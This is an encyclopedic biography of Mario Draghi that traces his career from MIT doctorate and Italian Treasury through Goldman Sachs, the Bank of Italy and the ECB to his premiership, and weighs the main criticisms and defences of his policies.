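# Mario Draghi: his career and public views, from MIT economist to EU competitiveness adviser

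## Economist, Treasury official, banker and governor, 1970–2011

Mario Draghi, born in Rome in 1947, is an Italian economist who has held several of Europe's most senior economic policy posts without ever standing for election. He ran the Italian Treasury from 1991 to 2001, worked at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, governed the Bank of Italy, was president of the European Central Bank (ECB) from 2011 to 2019 and was prime minister of Italy from 2021 to 2022. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, asked him for a report on the EU's competitiveness, which he delivered a year later. Admirers credit him with helping Italy join the euro and later with saving the currency. Critics fault him for selling public assets, pressing austerity on elected governments and moving too easily between the state and a bank that did business with states. When he became prime minister,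 the Cyprus Mail (2021) described a joke then popular on Italian social media, a picture of Draghi with one raised hand that could belong either to Milton Friedman, who advocated free markets, or to John Maynard Keynes, who advocated state intervention.

Most of the argument concerns government borrowing. The yield on a bond is the annual return a buyer gets at the bond's current price, and so roughly what the issuer would pay to borrow now. A bond that pays €5 a year for ever yields 5% at a price of €100. If investors take fright and the price drops to €80, the yield rises to 6.25%. The spread is the gap between one country's yield and that of a safer country, usually Germany. A primary surplus is government revenue minus spending, leaving out interest payments. These quantities determine whether a debt grows faster than the economy that has to carry it:

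change in debt ratio ≈ (r − g) × d − s

Here d is debt as a share of GDP, r is the average interest rate on that debt, g is the growth of GDP in money terms, and s is the primary surplus as a share of GDP. With debt at 120% of GDP, interest at 6% and growth at 4%, a government needs a primary surplus of 2.4% of GDP to keep the debt ratio stable.

To join the euro, a country had to meet the Maastricht criteria. Its budget deficit could be no more than 3% of GDP, and its public debt had to be below 60% of GDP or falling towards that level at a satisfactory pace. Other criteria covered inflation, long-term interest rates and the exchange rate. The deficit included interest payments, so a country with a large existing debt, like Italy in the 1990s, could run a primary surplus and still miss the deficit limit.

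### Training

Draghi took his first degree in 1970 at the Sapienza University of Rome under Federico Caffè, a Keynesian economist. His thesis dealt with the Werner Plan, an early scheme for European monetary union. In *The economic policy of Federico Caffè in our times*, a speech for the centenary of his teacher's birth, Draghi (2014) recalled arguing that the conditions for carrying out the plan "did not exist at that time". Some biographical accounts say the opposite, that he attacked the view that such a union was premature. His own account seems more reliable, even 44 years later, because as president of the ECB he had no obvious reason to invent early doubts about a single currency.

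He went from Rome to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Franco Modigliani and Robert Solow supervised his doctorate. He submitted his thesis, *Essays on Economic Theory and Applications*, in November 1976 and received the degree in 1977. It consists of three essays on what he called "quite unrelated problems".

The first concerns why output per hour tends to rise in booms and fall in slumps, although theory predicts that extra workers on the same machines will each add less. Many economists had concluded that labour shows increasing returns. Draghi argued that firms also run their machines harder in a boom, so a regression that leaves this out overstates labour's contribution. Using the ordinary method, he found that 1% more output in the US economy went with only 0.88% more hours of work. He then re-estimated the relation with instrumental variables, which are outside factors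 that move with output but, by assumption, not with the intensity of machine use. The figure rose to 1.23%, which implies diminishing returns, as theory predicts. The result depends on that assumption, and Draghi conceded that he had no other specific reason for his choice of instruments. He took some comfort from the fact that Solow had reached almost the same number by using electricity consumption to measure how hard machines were running.

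In the second essay, he showed that in one influential class of models, devaluation improves a country's balance of payments only under stricter conditions than economists had thought.

The third essay bears most on his later career. A planner faces unemployment now and also wants "reforms", meaning a better long-run mix of private and public consumption. If the planner spends whatever best stabilises demand this year, the spending alters private investment, and next year begins with a different capital stock from the one the long-run plan required. The planner has to compute a new plan, stabilises again, and never reaches the desired path. If the planner applies the long-run policies from the start, the model economy remains stable and eventually reaches full employment with the reforms in place. Draghi had in mind countries with a rich and a poor region, where governments kept sacrificing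 the development of the poor one to the management of demand. The model holds prices constant, and he admitted that the long-run policies might allow large swings along the way. Draghi said in the Caffè speech that demand and supply policies were both necessary, which is a reason not to read forty years of calls for structural reform back into this essay.

Draghi held chairs at Trento, Padua and Venice between 1975 and 1981 and then at Florence until 1991, according to the ECB's official biography, *Mario Draghi*. From 1984 to 1990 he was also an executive director of the World Bank.

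### The Treasury, 1991–2001

Draghi became director general of the Treasury, its most senior civil servant, in 1991. The state then owned twelve of Italy's twenty largest non-financial companies, and public institutions held about 80% of bank deposits. Interest on the public debt had risen from 5% of GDP to more than 10% during the 1980s. Between May and September 1992, the lira lost over a fifth of its value against the German mark.

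Italy began selling state companies during this crisis. On 2 June 1992 Draghi boarded the royal yacht Britannia, docked near Rome, to ask British bankers for help. Business Standard recalled the scene after much of the programme had been reversed. *Privatization in Italy 1993-2002* (Goldstein, 2003) describes the procedure. The government turned public bodies into joint-stock companies owned solely by the Treasury, which removed directors chosen by political parties. From June 1993 Draghi, as the Treasury's director general, chaired a committee with four outside experts that advised on timetables, methods of sale and which banks should manage the sales. Ministers made the decisions, and the committee's views on price did not bind them. The government sold the banks first, because state banks might otherwise have bought the industrial companies and returned them to public control. The oil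 group ENI, Telecom Italia and the electricity company ENEL followed.

Privatisation receipts came to €121.3 billion between 1993 and 2001. Only €50.4 billion of that came from sales that transferred control, including €13.4 billion from sales to foundations. Excluding those purchases leaves about €37 billion of what Goldstein calls "pure" privatisation.

Under a 1993 law, the money from the sales went into a separate fund that retired government bonds, so it reduced the debt but not the deficit. Italy's debt was about 120% of GDP, twice the Maastricht figure, and the country could pass the debt test only by showing that the ratio was falling. The sales, worth around 1% of GDP a year, helped it do this.

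The deficit test was harder to meet. The deficit fell from about 7% of GDP in 1996 to 2.7% in 1997, the year on which EU leaders judged the applicants. A one-off "euro tax" and restraint on spending contributed to the fall, but cheaper borrowing contributed more. The yield on ten-year bonds fell from 14% in March 1995 to below 6% by the end of 1997. With debt at 120% of GDP, each percentage point off the average interest rate eventually saves 1.2% of GDP a year. Goldstein thinks privatisation probably helped here too, by making the government's promises more credible to lenders.

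Draghi also led the drafting of the 1998 financial markets law, which Italians call the Draghi law. To protect small investors, it required companies to disclose more and regulated takeover bids and shareholder pacts. It came too late to affect the 1997 figures, though histories often list it among the steps to the euro. Goldstein reports that Italy rose three points on a standard index of investor protection, but that the stock market grew far less than economists had expected from such a change and small shareholders had never used their new power to sue directors.

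Draghi shares the credit for Italy's entry into the euro. Euromoney, writing as another government took office, put him and the Treasury minister, Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, at the centre of the euro tax and the deficit cut. Draghi had stayed through four changes of government since 1991, which gave a long programme the continuity it needed. But ministers had to get the tax through parliament and answer for it to voters. Yields also fell partly because investors bet that Italy would join, and such bets make entry more likely.

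Some criticisms of how Italy sold its companies are stronger than others. Goldstein compared 25 companies in the two years before and after their sale with private firms in the same industries. Investment and sales rose significantly, but efficiency did not improve by a statistically significant amount. The sample is small and the period short, so this is weak evidence of failure, but it also doesn't support the larger promises of 1992.

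More damagingly, the Court of Auditors, which checks Italy's public accounts, attributed the higher profits of privatised utilities largely to higher charges, well above those in other European countries, and only in smaller part to lower costs, according to Blitz Quotidiano. It also criticised opaque procedures, delays in paying money into the debt fund and costs of €2.2 billion, which was less than 2% of the proceeds. Still, the court judged that the programme had substantially met its long-term goals. Zammartino (2021), in *Le privatizzazioni in Italia tra Stato e mercato*, calls the reduction of public debt through such sales a "chimera". This is fair on scale, since by an estimate Goldstein cites, all of Italy's public enterprises together were worth only 15% of the debt.

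Telecom Italia is the critics' best case. The government merged the state telephone companies before selling them in 1997, although selling them separately would have created competition at once and, Goldstein suggests, might have raised more money. Two years later Olivetti, a company a fifth of its size, bought Telecom Italia largely on credit, and the core shareholders sold for twice what they had paid the Treasury. In 2001, when the Draghi law had been in force for three years, Pirelli and the Benetton family took control of Olivetti. They paid a premium of about 80% to a few large shareholders and kept their stake small enough to avoid having to make an offer to the others.

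A different charge concerns the Treasury's use of currency swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments in different currencies at agreed rates. If those rates differ from the market's, one party can receive money early and give it back later, which is effectively a loan. In *Revealed*, a 2003 article in the trade magazine *Risk*, Dunbar wrote that Italy's Treasury had regularly used swaps since 1996 to improve its published debt and deficit ratios, and cited one such deal from 1997. The Italian economist Gustavo Piga had accused eurozone governments of "window dressing" in 2001. Both periods fall within Draghi's time as director general. The charge holds as a criticism of the Treasury's methods, but it does not establish that Italy would have missed the 3% limit without the swaps. Italy cleared the limit by 0.3% of GDP, roughly €3 billion, and Dunbar gives no amount for the Italian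 trades.

### Goldman Sachs and the Greek swap, 2002–2005

Draghi left the Treasury in 2001. In 2002 he became vice-chairman and managing director of Goldman Sachs International, the bank's London-based arm, where he worked on European strategy and relations with companies and governments. He stayed until 2005. By then the bank had helped Greece lower its recorded debt with a more elaborate version of the technique Italy had used.

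Greece had borrowed in dollars and yen, which both rose against the euro in 1999 and 2000, making the debt larger in euros. An ordinary swap would have fixed the debt at the current exchange rate. Goldman Sachs says in its own account of the transactions that the contracts of December 2000 and June 2001 used a historical rate instead.

This example uses round numbers and invented exchange rates, because the real rates are not public. At $0.90 to the euro, a debt of $10 billion is worth €11.1 billion. A swap that uses an older rate of $1.10 converts it to €9.1 billion. Greece's recorded debt falls by €2 billion, although it still owes its American lenders $10 billion. Goldman is €2 billion worse off, because it has promised to supply $10 billion for €9.1 billion. To compensate the bank, the two sides sign a second contract, a long-term interest rate swap on terms that favour Goldman. Greece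 has in effect borrowed €2 billion and will repay it through that contract. EU accounting rules did not count the market value of such swaps as debt, so the loan did not appear in Greece's recorded debt.

According to Goldman, the actual deal reduced Greece's recorded debt by €2.367 billion, from 105.3% of GDP to 103.7%. Dunbar, writing when neither party would comment, said that the contracts used a weaker euro and that Greece received cash at the start. Goldman's version fits the arithmetic better, because only a stronger euro makes a dollar debt smaller in euros.

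Dunbar and Martinuzzi (2012), in *Goldman's Secret Greece Loan Reveals Sinners*, quote a later head of the Greek debt agency as saying that on the first day of the loan Greece owed €600 million more than the €2.8 billion it had borrowed, and that by 2005 it owed €5.1 billion.

Contrary to a common claim, the swap did not get Greece into the euro. The *Observer* corrected an article by Wachman (2010) on this point. EU leaders had already approved Greek membership in June 2000, and Greek debt was well above the 60% limit both with the swap (103.7% of GDP) and without it (105.3%). Greece's misreported deficits mattered far more. The 1999 deficit was officially estimated at 1.6% of GDP and later revised to 5.8%, according to *The Greek data crises*.

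Gerald Corrigan, a senior Goldman Sachs executive, said in 2010 that the bank's 2001 swap deal with Greece did not break the rules of the time, but he conceded that the bank should have been more open, as reported in MercoPress' *Goldman Sachs defends 2001 swap-deal to mask debts of Greece* (2010).

When Draghi became a candidate for the ECB presidency in 2011, critics argued that a former Goldman executive who had dealt with governments had a conflict of interest in a crisis that began with Greek debt. He replied that he "knew nothing" about the arrangement and "had nothing to do with it". He was still at the Italian Treasury when Greece and Goldman signed the deal, which supports his claim that he had no part in making it. Dunbar names Antigone Loudiadis at Goldman and Christopher Sardelis at the Greek debt office as the people who ran the business.

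His answer, read broadly, is harder to accept for the years that followed. Dunbar's article appeared in 2003, when Draghi was a vice-chairman of the firm it described, and the parties restructured the swap in August 2005, while he was still there. The Market Oracle's *Falsification of Greek public finance data*, citing an audit by the EU statistics office Eurostat, reports that the undisclosed debt rose from €2.83 billion in 2001 to €5.125 billion in 2006. Draghi could have known of the swap, although none of this shows that he took part in it, and a denial limited to the original deal would have been safer. Central Banking's *Eurostat continues to deny knowledge of Greece-Goldman swaps* reports that Eurostat said it had learned of the swaps only in early 2010, despite the *Risk* article and a Goldman official's testimony that the bank had informed it.

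### The Bank of Italy, 2006–2011

Antonio Fazio, governor of the Bank of Italy since 1993, resigned in December 2005 over accusations that he had used his supervisory powers to help an Italian bidder for the bank Antonveneta against a Dutch one. Draghi succeeded him on 16 January 2006. Parliament had just replaced the governor's life tenure with a six-year term. Draghi, an outsider with an international reputation, suited a central bank that had lost much of its standing.

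In April 2006 he also became chairman of the Financial Stability Forum, a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that shared assessments of risks to the financial system. After the 2008 crash, the G20 governments enlarged it and renamed it the Financial Stability Board, and Draghi remained chairman. The board agrees standards that its members then adopt at home, because it cannot make law itself. Under Draghi, it worked on the risks posed by banks whose failure would endanger the whole system.

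His record as a supervisor in Italy later came under attack over Monte dei Paschi di Siena, the country's oldest bank. The bank had lost about €370 million on a transaction with Deutsche Bank known as Santorini. In 2008 the two banks agreed a second trade that mirrored the first, which let Monte dei Paschi book an immediate gain to cover the loss while the cost was spread over later years. When the scandal broke in 2013, the Bank of Italy said that managers had hidden documents from it. But inspectors had recognised the mirror trade in a 2010 report, two years before anyone alerted prosecutors, according to Bloomberg's *Bank of Italy Knew for Years Paschi Masked Losses, Report Shows*.

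The report is evidence against the institution Draghi led, but it does not show whether he read it or, if he did, what he decided. Italian courts eventually acquitted the bankers accused over the trades, but the trials were not about whether the supervisor should have acted sooner.

In the summer of 2011 investors were selling Italian bonds, and the spread over German bonds was widening fast. On 5 August, in his last important act as governor, Draghi joined the ECB president, Jean-Claude Trichet, in sending a confidential letter to the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi. EU leaders had already chosen Draghi to succeed Trichet. The two men asked for a balanced budget in 2013, a year earlier than planned, along with pension cuts, easier dismissal of workers, company-level wage bargaining and large-scale privatisation of local services. They also wanted the government to act by decree and parliament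 to ratify the decree by the end of September.

The newspaper *Corriere della Sera* obtained the letter that month and called it harsh "almost to the point of cynicism" (translated by ForexLive, 2011). The letter offered no help in return, but Berlusconi's government understood the implied bargain. Three days after the letter's date, the ECB began buying Italian bonds, and yields fell from above 6% to about 5%.

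Defenders of the letter argue that a central bank about to buy a government's bonds has to know whether that government will mend its finances, or it ends up financing the delay. Critics object that two unelected officials secretly drew up a programme for a parliament, including matters well outside monetary policy, such as dismissal rules. The secrecy is hardest to defend, because Italians could not judge a programme whose origin they did not know. Within days the cabinet issued a decree that brought the balanced-budget target forward to 2013 and opened the way to company-level bargaining. The decree did not restore investors' confidence for long, and Italian bond yields were back above 6% when Draghi took office in Frankfurt on 1 November. Berlusconi resigned eleven days later.

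## President of the European Central Bank, 2011–2019

Italian ten-year bond yields were still above 7% two weeks after Berlusconi resigned. Greece, Ireland and Portugal could already no longer borrow from private investors at rates they could afford, and relied on loans from other European governments and the International Monetary Fund. Draghi's first problem at the ECB was that investors' fear of a default could cause one.

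A government that borrows in its own currency can, as a last resort, have its central bank create the money to repay its debt. Italy gave up that power when it joined the euro. An investor who expected others to stop lending to Italy therefore had good reason to stop too, even if he thought the country could service its debt at normal interest rates.

The primary surplus that holds a government's debt ratio steady is (r − g) × d / (1 + g), a slightly more exact version of the earlier formula. With debt at 120% of GDP and nominal growth of 1%, the required surplus is about 1.2% of GDP at 2% interest and about 7.1% at 7% interest. The latter is more than Italy managed even in 1997, when it was straining to qualify for the euro.

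A rise in market rates increases the cost of existing debt only as the government refinances it. If a seventh of the debt falls due each year, a jump in the market rate from 2% to 7% raises the average rate to about 2.7% after one year and 4.1% after three. The required surplus rises to about 2% of GDP and then 3.7%. On this arithmetic, a government can survive a panic lasting some months, but only if someone buys the new bonds that replace the old ones. Banks made matters worse because they held large amounts of their own government's debt. When its price fell, the banks looked weaker, and investors worried that the government would have to rescue them.

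De Grauwe and Ji (2013), in *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone*, tested this account by comparing euro countries with countries that borrow in their own currencies. They found that much of the rise in euro spreads in 2010 and 2011 had no connection with debt ratios or other fundamentals, and they found nothing similar in the other group. Their method may overstate the panic because it counts any rise that the chosen fundamentals fail to explain as panic, but this flaw is less likely to explain the contrast between the two groups.

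### Rate cuts and three-year loans

Two days after Draghi took office, the ECB's Governing Council, made up of the bank's executive board and the governors of the national central banks, cut the main interest rate from 1.5% to 1.25%. In December it cut the rate again, to 1%. Together, the two cuts reversed both of Trichet's increases from earlier in the year.

The Council also offered banks three-year loans in whatever amount they wanted, against collateral. On 21 December 2011, 523 banks took €489 billion, and on 29 February 2012, 800 banks took €530 billion. Roughly half of the total replaced shorter ECB loans. The loans averted a funding crisis among banks that could no longer borrow from each other. Italian and Spanish banks put part of the money into their own governments' bonds, and Italian ten-year yields fell below 5% in March. But these purchases also left the banks more exposed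 to their governments. When investors lost confidence again that spring, Spain had to ask other euro countries for up to €100 billion to rescue its banks.

### "Whatever it takes"

By 24 July 2012, ten-year government bond yields were about 7.6% in Spain and 6.6% in Italy. Two days later, Draghi told an investment conference in London that, within its mandate, the ECB was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro". In *After a Tumultuous Stint, Mario Draghi Is Leaving the ECB*, Smith (2019) judged that the words "whatever it takes" would define his legacy.

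In the same speech, Draghi made a legal argument that attracted less attention. He said that part of the spread reflected redenomination risk, the risk that a country leaves the euro and repays its debts in a new, weaker currency. If investors see a 10% chance that Italy leaves within a year, and expect the new currency to lose 30% of its value, they expect to lose 3% and ask for about three percentage points more interest. Italian firms and households then pay more as well, whatever rate the ECB sets. Draghi concluded that spreads of this kind obstructed monetary policy and so fell within the ECB's mandate.

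The Council had not approved a programme when he spoke. It set out the terms of Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT) on 6 September. The ECB would buy government bonds from investors, mainly bonds with one to three years left to run, and set no limit in advance. The country concerned first had to accept a programme of conditions from the euro area's rescue fund, and the ECB could stop buying if the country broke them. The ECB gave up any claim to be repaid before private investors, because that priority would have made their bonds riskier. It also promised to withdraw as much money from the banking system as it spent on the bonds. Jens Weidmann, president of the German Bundesbank, cast the only vote against.

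No country ever applied, and the ECB never bought a bond under OMT. The offer worked much as deposit insurance stops a bank run. Investors who know that a large buyer stands ready have less reason to sell before others do. Yields then fall, the debt becomes easier to service, and the buyer does not need to buy. This works only if investors believe the promise, so it mattered that the ECB set no limit on its purchases. Political support also mattered, because the rescue fund could not have approved the programmes on which OMT depended without Germany's acquiescence. The day after the speech, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the French president, François Hollande, publicly pledged to protect the euro.

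On the day of the September announcement, the Spanish ten-year yield was about 6% and the Italian about 5.3%. By the end of 2012 they had fallen to about 5.3% and 4.5%, although both countries' debt ratios were still rising.

To separate the effect of Draghi's announcements from other news that moved yields that summer, Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements*, regressed daily changes in yields on the three days when he spoke about the policy (26 July, 2 August and 6 September) and on surprises in economic data. They attributed a fall of about two percentage points in two-year Spanish and Italian yields to the announcements, and found no comparable movement in Germany or France. When they put that fall into a statistical model of the four economies, it raised GDP over three years by about 2% in Spain and 1.5% in Italy. The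 GDP estimate is less firm than the yield estimate because it relies on relationships observed before the crisis. Two of the three economists worked at the ECB.

Acharya, Eisert, Eufinger and Hirsch (2019) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Whatever It Takes*. They matched large bank loans to the borrowers' accounts and compared banks by how much they had gained on their southern European bonds. The gains strengthened the banks, which lent more. But the borrowers mostly built up cash, and the economists found no significant rise in their investment or employment. Banks that were still weak after the announcement tended to extend cheap loans to failing customers, and healthy firms in the same industries suffered from the competition. The two studies are compatible because the first measures an entire economy that no longer feared a break-up of the euro, while the second compares borrowers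 within it and so cannot detect a benefit that reached all of them. Acharya and colleagues do show that OMT could not replace a proper recapitalisation of the banks.

### Negative rates and quantitative easing

Once the panic had passed, the ECB faced inflation that was too low. Its aim at the time was a rate below, but close to, 2%. Euro-area inflation was 0.7% in October 2013 and negative by December 2014. With the main rate almost at zero, the Council turned to two tools it had never used.

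Since June 2014 banks had been paying to keep spare money at the ECB, which gave them a reason to lend it or buy other assets. The second tool was quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to lower long-term interest rates. The ECB and the national central banks paid for the bonds with newly created money. Their purchases raised bond prices and lowered yields, and the sellers had to put the money somewhere else. Some of it left the euro area, which weakened the euro and helped exporters.

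| Decision | Deposit rate | Bond purchases |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | −0.1% | None |
| September 2014 | −0.2% | Private-sector debt only |
| January 2015 | −0.2% | €60 billion a month from March 2015, mostly government bonds |
| December 2015 | −0.3% | Extended to March 2017 |
| March 2016 | −0.4% | €80 billion a month from April 2016 |
| December 2016 | −0.4% | €60 billion a month from April 2017 |
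| October 2017 | −0.4% | €30 billion a month from January 2018 |
| June 2018 | −0.4% | €15 billion a month from October, ending in December |
| September 2019 | −0.5% | Restarted at €20 billion a month from November |

By the end of 2018 the ECB had bought about €2.6 trillion of assets. Unlike OMT, the programme covered all countries whose bonds met its standards, and the ECB divided its purchases roughly in proportion to each country's share of its capital. The ECB could hold no more than a third of any government's eligible bonds.

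In June 2018 Draghi reported a staff estimate that the measures taken since mid-2014 would raise euro-area growth and inflation by about 1.9 percentage points each in total between 2016 and 2020. Such estimates deserve some suspicion, because *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková, Kempf and Pástor, 2021) compared 54 studies of quantitative easing in several economies and found that central bank researchers reported larger effects on output and inflation than academics did. Even if the staff estimate was right, the policy fell short of its aim, as inflation averaged about 1.2% over Draghi's eight years.

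The evidence on negative rates is more divided. Heider, Saidi and Schepens (2019), in *Life below Zero*, compared banks that relied heavily on deposits with banks that did not, before and after June 2014. Banks hesitate to charge ordinary savers, so negative rates squeeze deposit-reliant banks more. Those banks lent less than the others, and to riskier firms. Altavilla, Burlon, Giannetti and Holton (2022), in *Is There a Zero Lower Bound?*, found that sound banks did charge their corporate depositors, and that firms with a lot of cash responded by investing more. Negative rates therefore had some of the intended effect, but hurt banks that depended on household savings.

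The restart of net purchases in September 2019, seven weeks before Draghi left, drew the most open opposition of his presidency, from several central bank governors including those of Germany, France and the Netherlands. Inside Paradeplatz, a hostile Swiss finance blog, wrote that any hope of a return to normal policy was gone. This proved wrong, as the ECB ended net purchases under the programme in July 2022 and its deposit rate reached 4% in 2023.

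### Did he finance governments?

Draghi's defenders hold that he saved the euro without exceeding his mandate. They argue that a central bank cannot keep prices stable in a currency that is breaking up, or steer an economy if its interest rate has no effect in a third of that economy. They see cheaper borrowing for governments as a side effect.

Weidmann thought OMT amounted to financing governments by printing money. Hans-Werner Sinn, then president of Germany's Ifo economic research institute, compared it with free insurance. Investors normally have to pay for protection against an Italian default, he argued, but the ECB was offering it at the expense of taxpayers in other countries, whose parliaments had not voted for it. Both men also argued that low yields relieve governments of the need to reform. OMT's conditions were supposed to prevent this, but Italy benefited from lower yields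 without ever accepting the conditions.

The legal part of the dispute concerns Article 123 of the EU treaty, which forbids the ECB from buying bonds directly from governments. It may buy them from investors, but not to get around the ban. Peter Gauweiler, a conservative German politician, and other plaintiffs challenged OMT before the German Constitutional Court. In 2014 the court indicated that it thought OMT was unlawful and, for the first time, referred a case to the Court of Justice of the EU.

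In its *Gauweiler* judgment of June 2015, the Court of Justice upheld OMT. It held that the aim of a measure determines whether it is monetary policy, even if the measure also affects government finances. It also held that the ECB may buy bonds from investors as long as nobody can buy a new bond certain that the ECB will then buy it from them. The German court accepted the judgment in June 2016 on several conditions, including that the ECB limit the volume of purchases from the outset, leave time between a bond's issue and its purchase, and buy only the bonds of countries that could still borrow in the market.

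The Court of Justice rejected the challenge to quantitative easing in *Weiss* in December 2018, but Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow that judgment in May 2020, after Draghi had left the ECB. It ruled by seven votes to one that the ECB had exceeded its powers, because the bank had not shown that it weighed the programme's monetary benefits against the effects on savers, house prices and banks. It also called the Court of Justice's review of this question untenable. The ECB then supplied documents on its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued.

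The defenders have the stronger legal argument. Even in 2020, the German court did not find that the ECB had broken the ban on financing governments, partly because of the one-third limit and the fixed country shares. It objected to missing reasons, which the ECB could supply afterwards. But a ruling on whether a programme has adequate safeguards does not settle whether it made governments complacent.

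Italy's record partly supports the critics. Its interest bill fell from about 5% of GDP in 2012 to 3.4% in 2019, but Italian governments spent much of the saving. Over the same period, the primary surplus slipped from a little over 2% of GDP to less than 2%, and debt rose from about 126% of GDP to 134%. Italy's harshest pension reform dates from December 2011, when yields were close to 7%, but Matteo Renzi's government loosened the rules on dismissal in 2014 and 2015, when interest rates were low. The ECB's purchases weakened market discipline but did not end it. In 2018 a new coalition planned a larger deficit in defiance of the EU's rules, and the gap between Italian and German bond yields rose above three percentage points while the ECB was still buying bonds. The coalition then reduced its deficit target.

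### Too slow, or too harsh

Other critics think Draghi did too little for the unemployed. The US Federal Reserve began quantitative easing in November 2008, more than six years before the ECB did. If the ECB's estimates are even half right, an earlier start would have spared the euro area some of its lost output. Draghi faced real obstacles, including strong German opposition and the *Gauweiler* case, which was still open when he announced the purchases. But the Council could have acted in 2013 on the evidence it had about falling inflation.

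He also supported tighter budgets during a recession. In February 2012 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the European social model had "already gone". By August 2014 he was asking governments with room in their budgets to spend more, a substantial change from the letter to Berlusconi three years earlier.

The ECB's treatment of Greece in 2015 is the part of Draghi's record that his admirers find hardest to defend. On 4 February, ten days after the left-wing party Syriza won an election on a promise to end austerity, the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as collateral for its ordinary loans. Greek banks then had to rely on emergency loans from their own central bank, which the ECB's Council could limit. The Council raised the limit in steps to about €89 billion as depositors withdrew their money. In late June the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum on the creditors'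 terms, and on 28 June the Council refused to raise the limit further. The next day Greece closed its banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Voters rejected the terms on 5 July by 61% to 39%, but Tsipras accepted similar terms eight days later.

Yanis Varoufakis, finance minister until the referendum, accused the ECB of using the banks to force a government to submit. Draghi replied that the rules allow emergency loans only to solvent banks with adequate collateral. Greek banks held large claims on a state that was about to lose its rescue programme, so their solvency depended on an agreement. His reply was consistent with the rules, and the Council had let the loans grow for five months. But whether the banks counted as solvent depended largely on decisions by the ECB and the other creditors, so applying the rule could not make the ECB neutral. The ECB also refused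 to release an outside legal opinion on its powers over emergency loans, and the EU's courts upheld the refusal. In July 2015, Draghi said that Greece plainly needed debt relief, which had been one of Syriza's main demands.

### The defence in Zurich

Draghi returned to this record on 1 October 2026 in a lecture at ETH Zurich, a technical university. The Swiss National Bank (SNB) holds the lecture in memory of Karl Brunner, a monetarist economist who wanted central banks to follow firm rules. The bank's chairman, Martin Schlegel, remarked in his introduction that Brunner might have said "A good system should work without a Mario Draghi", according to the SNB's *Tenth Karl Brunner Distinguished Lecture* (2026).

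Draghi started from what he called Brunner's condition, that a central bank can keep money stable only if governments control their debt. Puel (2026) summarises the rest of his argument in *Selon Mario Draghi l'Europe ne peut plus vivre sans croissance*. When interest rates exceed growth, governments are tempted to have the central bank pay for their rising debt. In the 2010s the ECB alone brought interest rates below growth, and Draghi credited independence, "correctly exercised", with protecting the euro. He conceded that relying on a central bank to support growth could not last, and that this arrangement no longer holds. Interest rates in Europe now depend increasingly on Washington and on the demand for capital from AI data centres, so growth is the variable that Europe can still influence.

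The claim about the 2010s gives the ECB too much credit. Long-term rates fell across rich countries in those years, and in Italy the average interest rate on the debt stayed above nominal growth even in 2019. The claim also helps his critics, perhaps more than he intended, because they had always said that the ECB was easing the burden of government debt, and he now listed that among its achievements. He can still argue, as the Court of Justice did, that a policy's effects are distinct from its purpose.

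His concession brings him closer to Weidmann on the limits of monetary policy, though not on the remedy. Extracts from the news agency LaPresse in Dagospia's *Mario Draghi dà un'altra sveglia all'Europa, ma i leaderini Ue sonnecchiano* (2026) give his estimate that an extra half a percentage point of growth a year until 2040, with part of the added revenue saved, would take Europe about a third of the way to sustainable debt. For a country with debt at 120% of GDP, the extra growth lowers the primary surplus it needs by about 0.6% of GDP. Budget discipline would have to close most of the remaining gap. He said that governments that had to choose between harsh budgets and their central bank had more often turned to the central bank.

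Four days later, a finews.ch commentary, *Mario Draghi ringt in Zürich um sein Vermächtnis* (2026), described Draghi as struggling for his legacy and said his years at the ECB had been anything but easy for the Swiss National Bank (SNB). From September 2011 the SNB had bought euros to stop the currency from falling below 1.20 francs. An article in NZZ (2012) identified the weak euro as the main danger to this policy and warned that Draghi's expansionary course raised the risk of inflation in the euro area. That inflation did not occur while he was in office, but the franc did come under upward pressure, and the SNB abandoned the floor on 15 January 2015, a week before Draghi announced quantitative easing. According to Brunetti and Föllmi (2021), in *Wenn eine geldpolitische Nebensache zur politischen Hauptsache wird*, efforts to limit the franc's rise increased the SNB's foreign reserves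 more than tenfold. However, the ECB's mandate does not cover Switzerland, and a break-up of the euro in 2012 would probably have driven far more money into francs.

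## Prime minister of Italy, 2021–2022

Italians elect parliament, and the president then appoints a prime minister, whose government must win a vote of confidence in both chambers. These rules allow a technocratic government, led by an unelected expert and supported by parties in parliament. The economist Mario Monti led one after Berlusconi resigned in 2011. Draghi formed another in February 2021, fifteen months after leaving the European Central Bank.

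### How he came to govern

Giuseppe Conte, a law professor close to the populist Five Star Movement, led a coalition of Five Star, the centre-left Democratic Party and smaller parties. In January 2021 Matteo Renzi, the leader of one of the smaller parties, withdrew his ministers in a dispute over how to spend some €209 billion of EU recovery money (Associated Press, 2021). Conte won the confidence votes that followed but fell short of an absolute majority in the Senate, and he resigned. Attempts to revive his coalition failed on 2 February.

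In *Dichiarazione del Presidente Mattarella al termine dell'incontro con il Presidente della Camera*, President Sergio Mattarella (2021) explained why he did not call an election. Italy had taken four months to get from the dissolution of parliament to a working government in 2013, and five in 2018. A similar delay would have left a caretaker government to run the vaccination campaign, handle the end of a ban on dismissals in March and meet the EU's April deadline for the recovery plan. He asked all parties to support a "high-profile" government not tied to any political formula, and the next day he invited Draghi to form it.

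Every large party joined Draghi's government except Giorgia Meloni's right-wing Brothers of Italy. Party politicians took 15 of the 24 cabinet seats. Draghi and eight other independents held the rest, including finance, justice, infrastructure and digital policy, on which much of the recovery plan depended. The government won confidence votes in the Senate, by 262 to 40 on 17 February, and in the Chamber of Deputies, by 535 to 56 the next day. Fifteen Five Star senators voted against it even though their party had joined the government, according to ANSA's *Draghi faces House confidence test after Senate triumph* (2021).

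### The recovery plan

In 2020 EU governments agreed to borrow together on a large scale and pass the money to member states as grants and cheap loans. Italy's recovery plan, its programme of investments and reforms paid for with this money, was the largest at €191.6 billion, of which €69 billion was grants and €122.6 billion loans. Draghi's government revised the first version, written by Conte's government, and sent the plan to Brussels on 30 April 2021. EU finance ministers approved it on 13 July.

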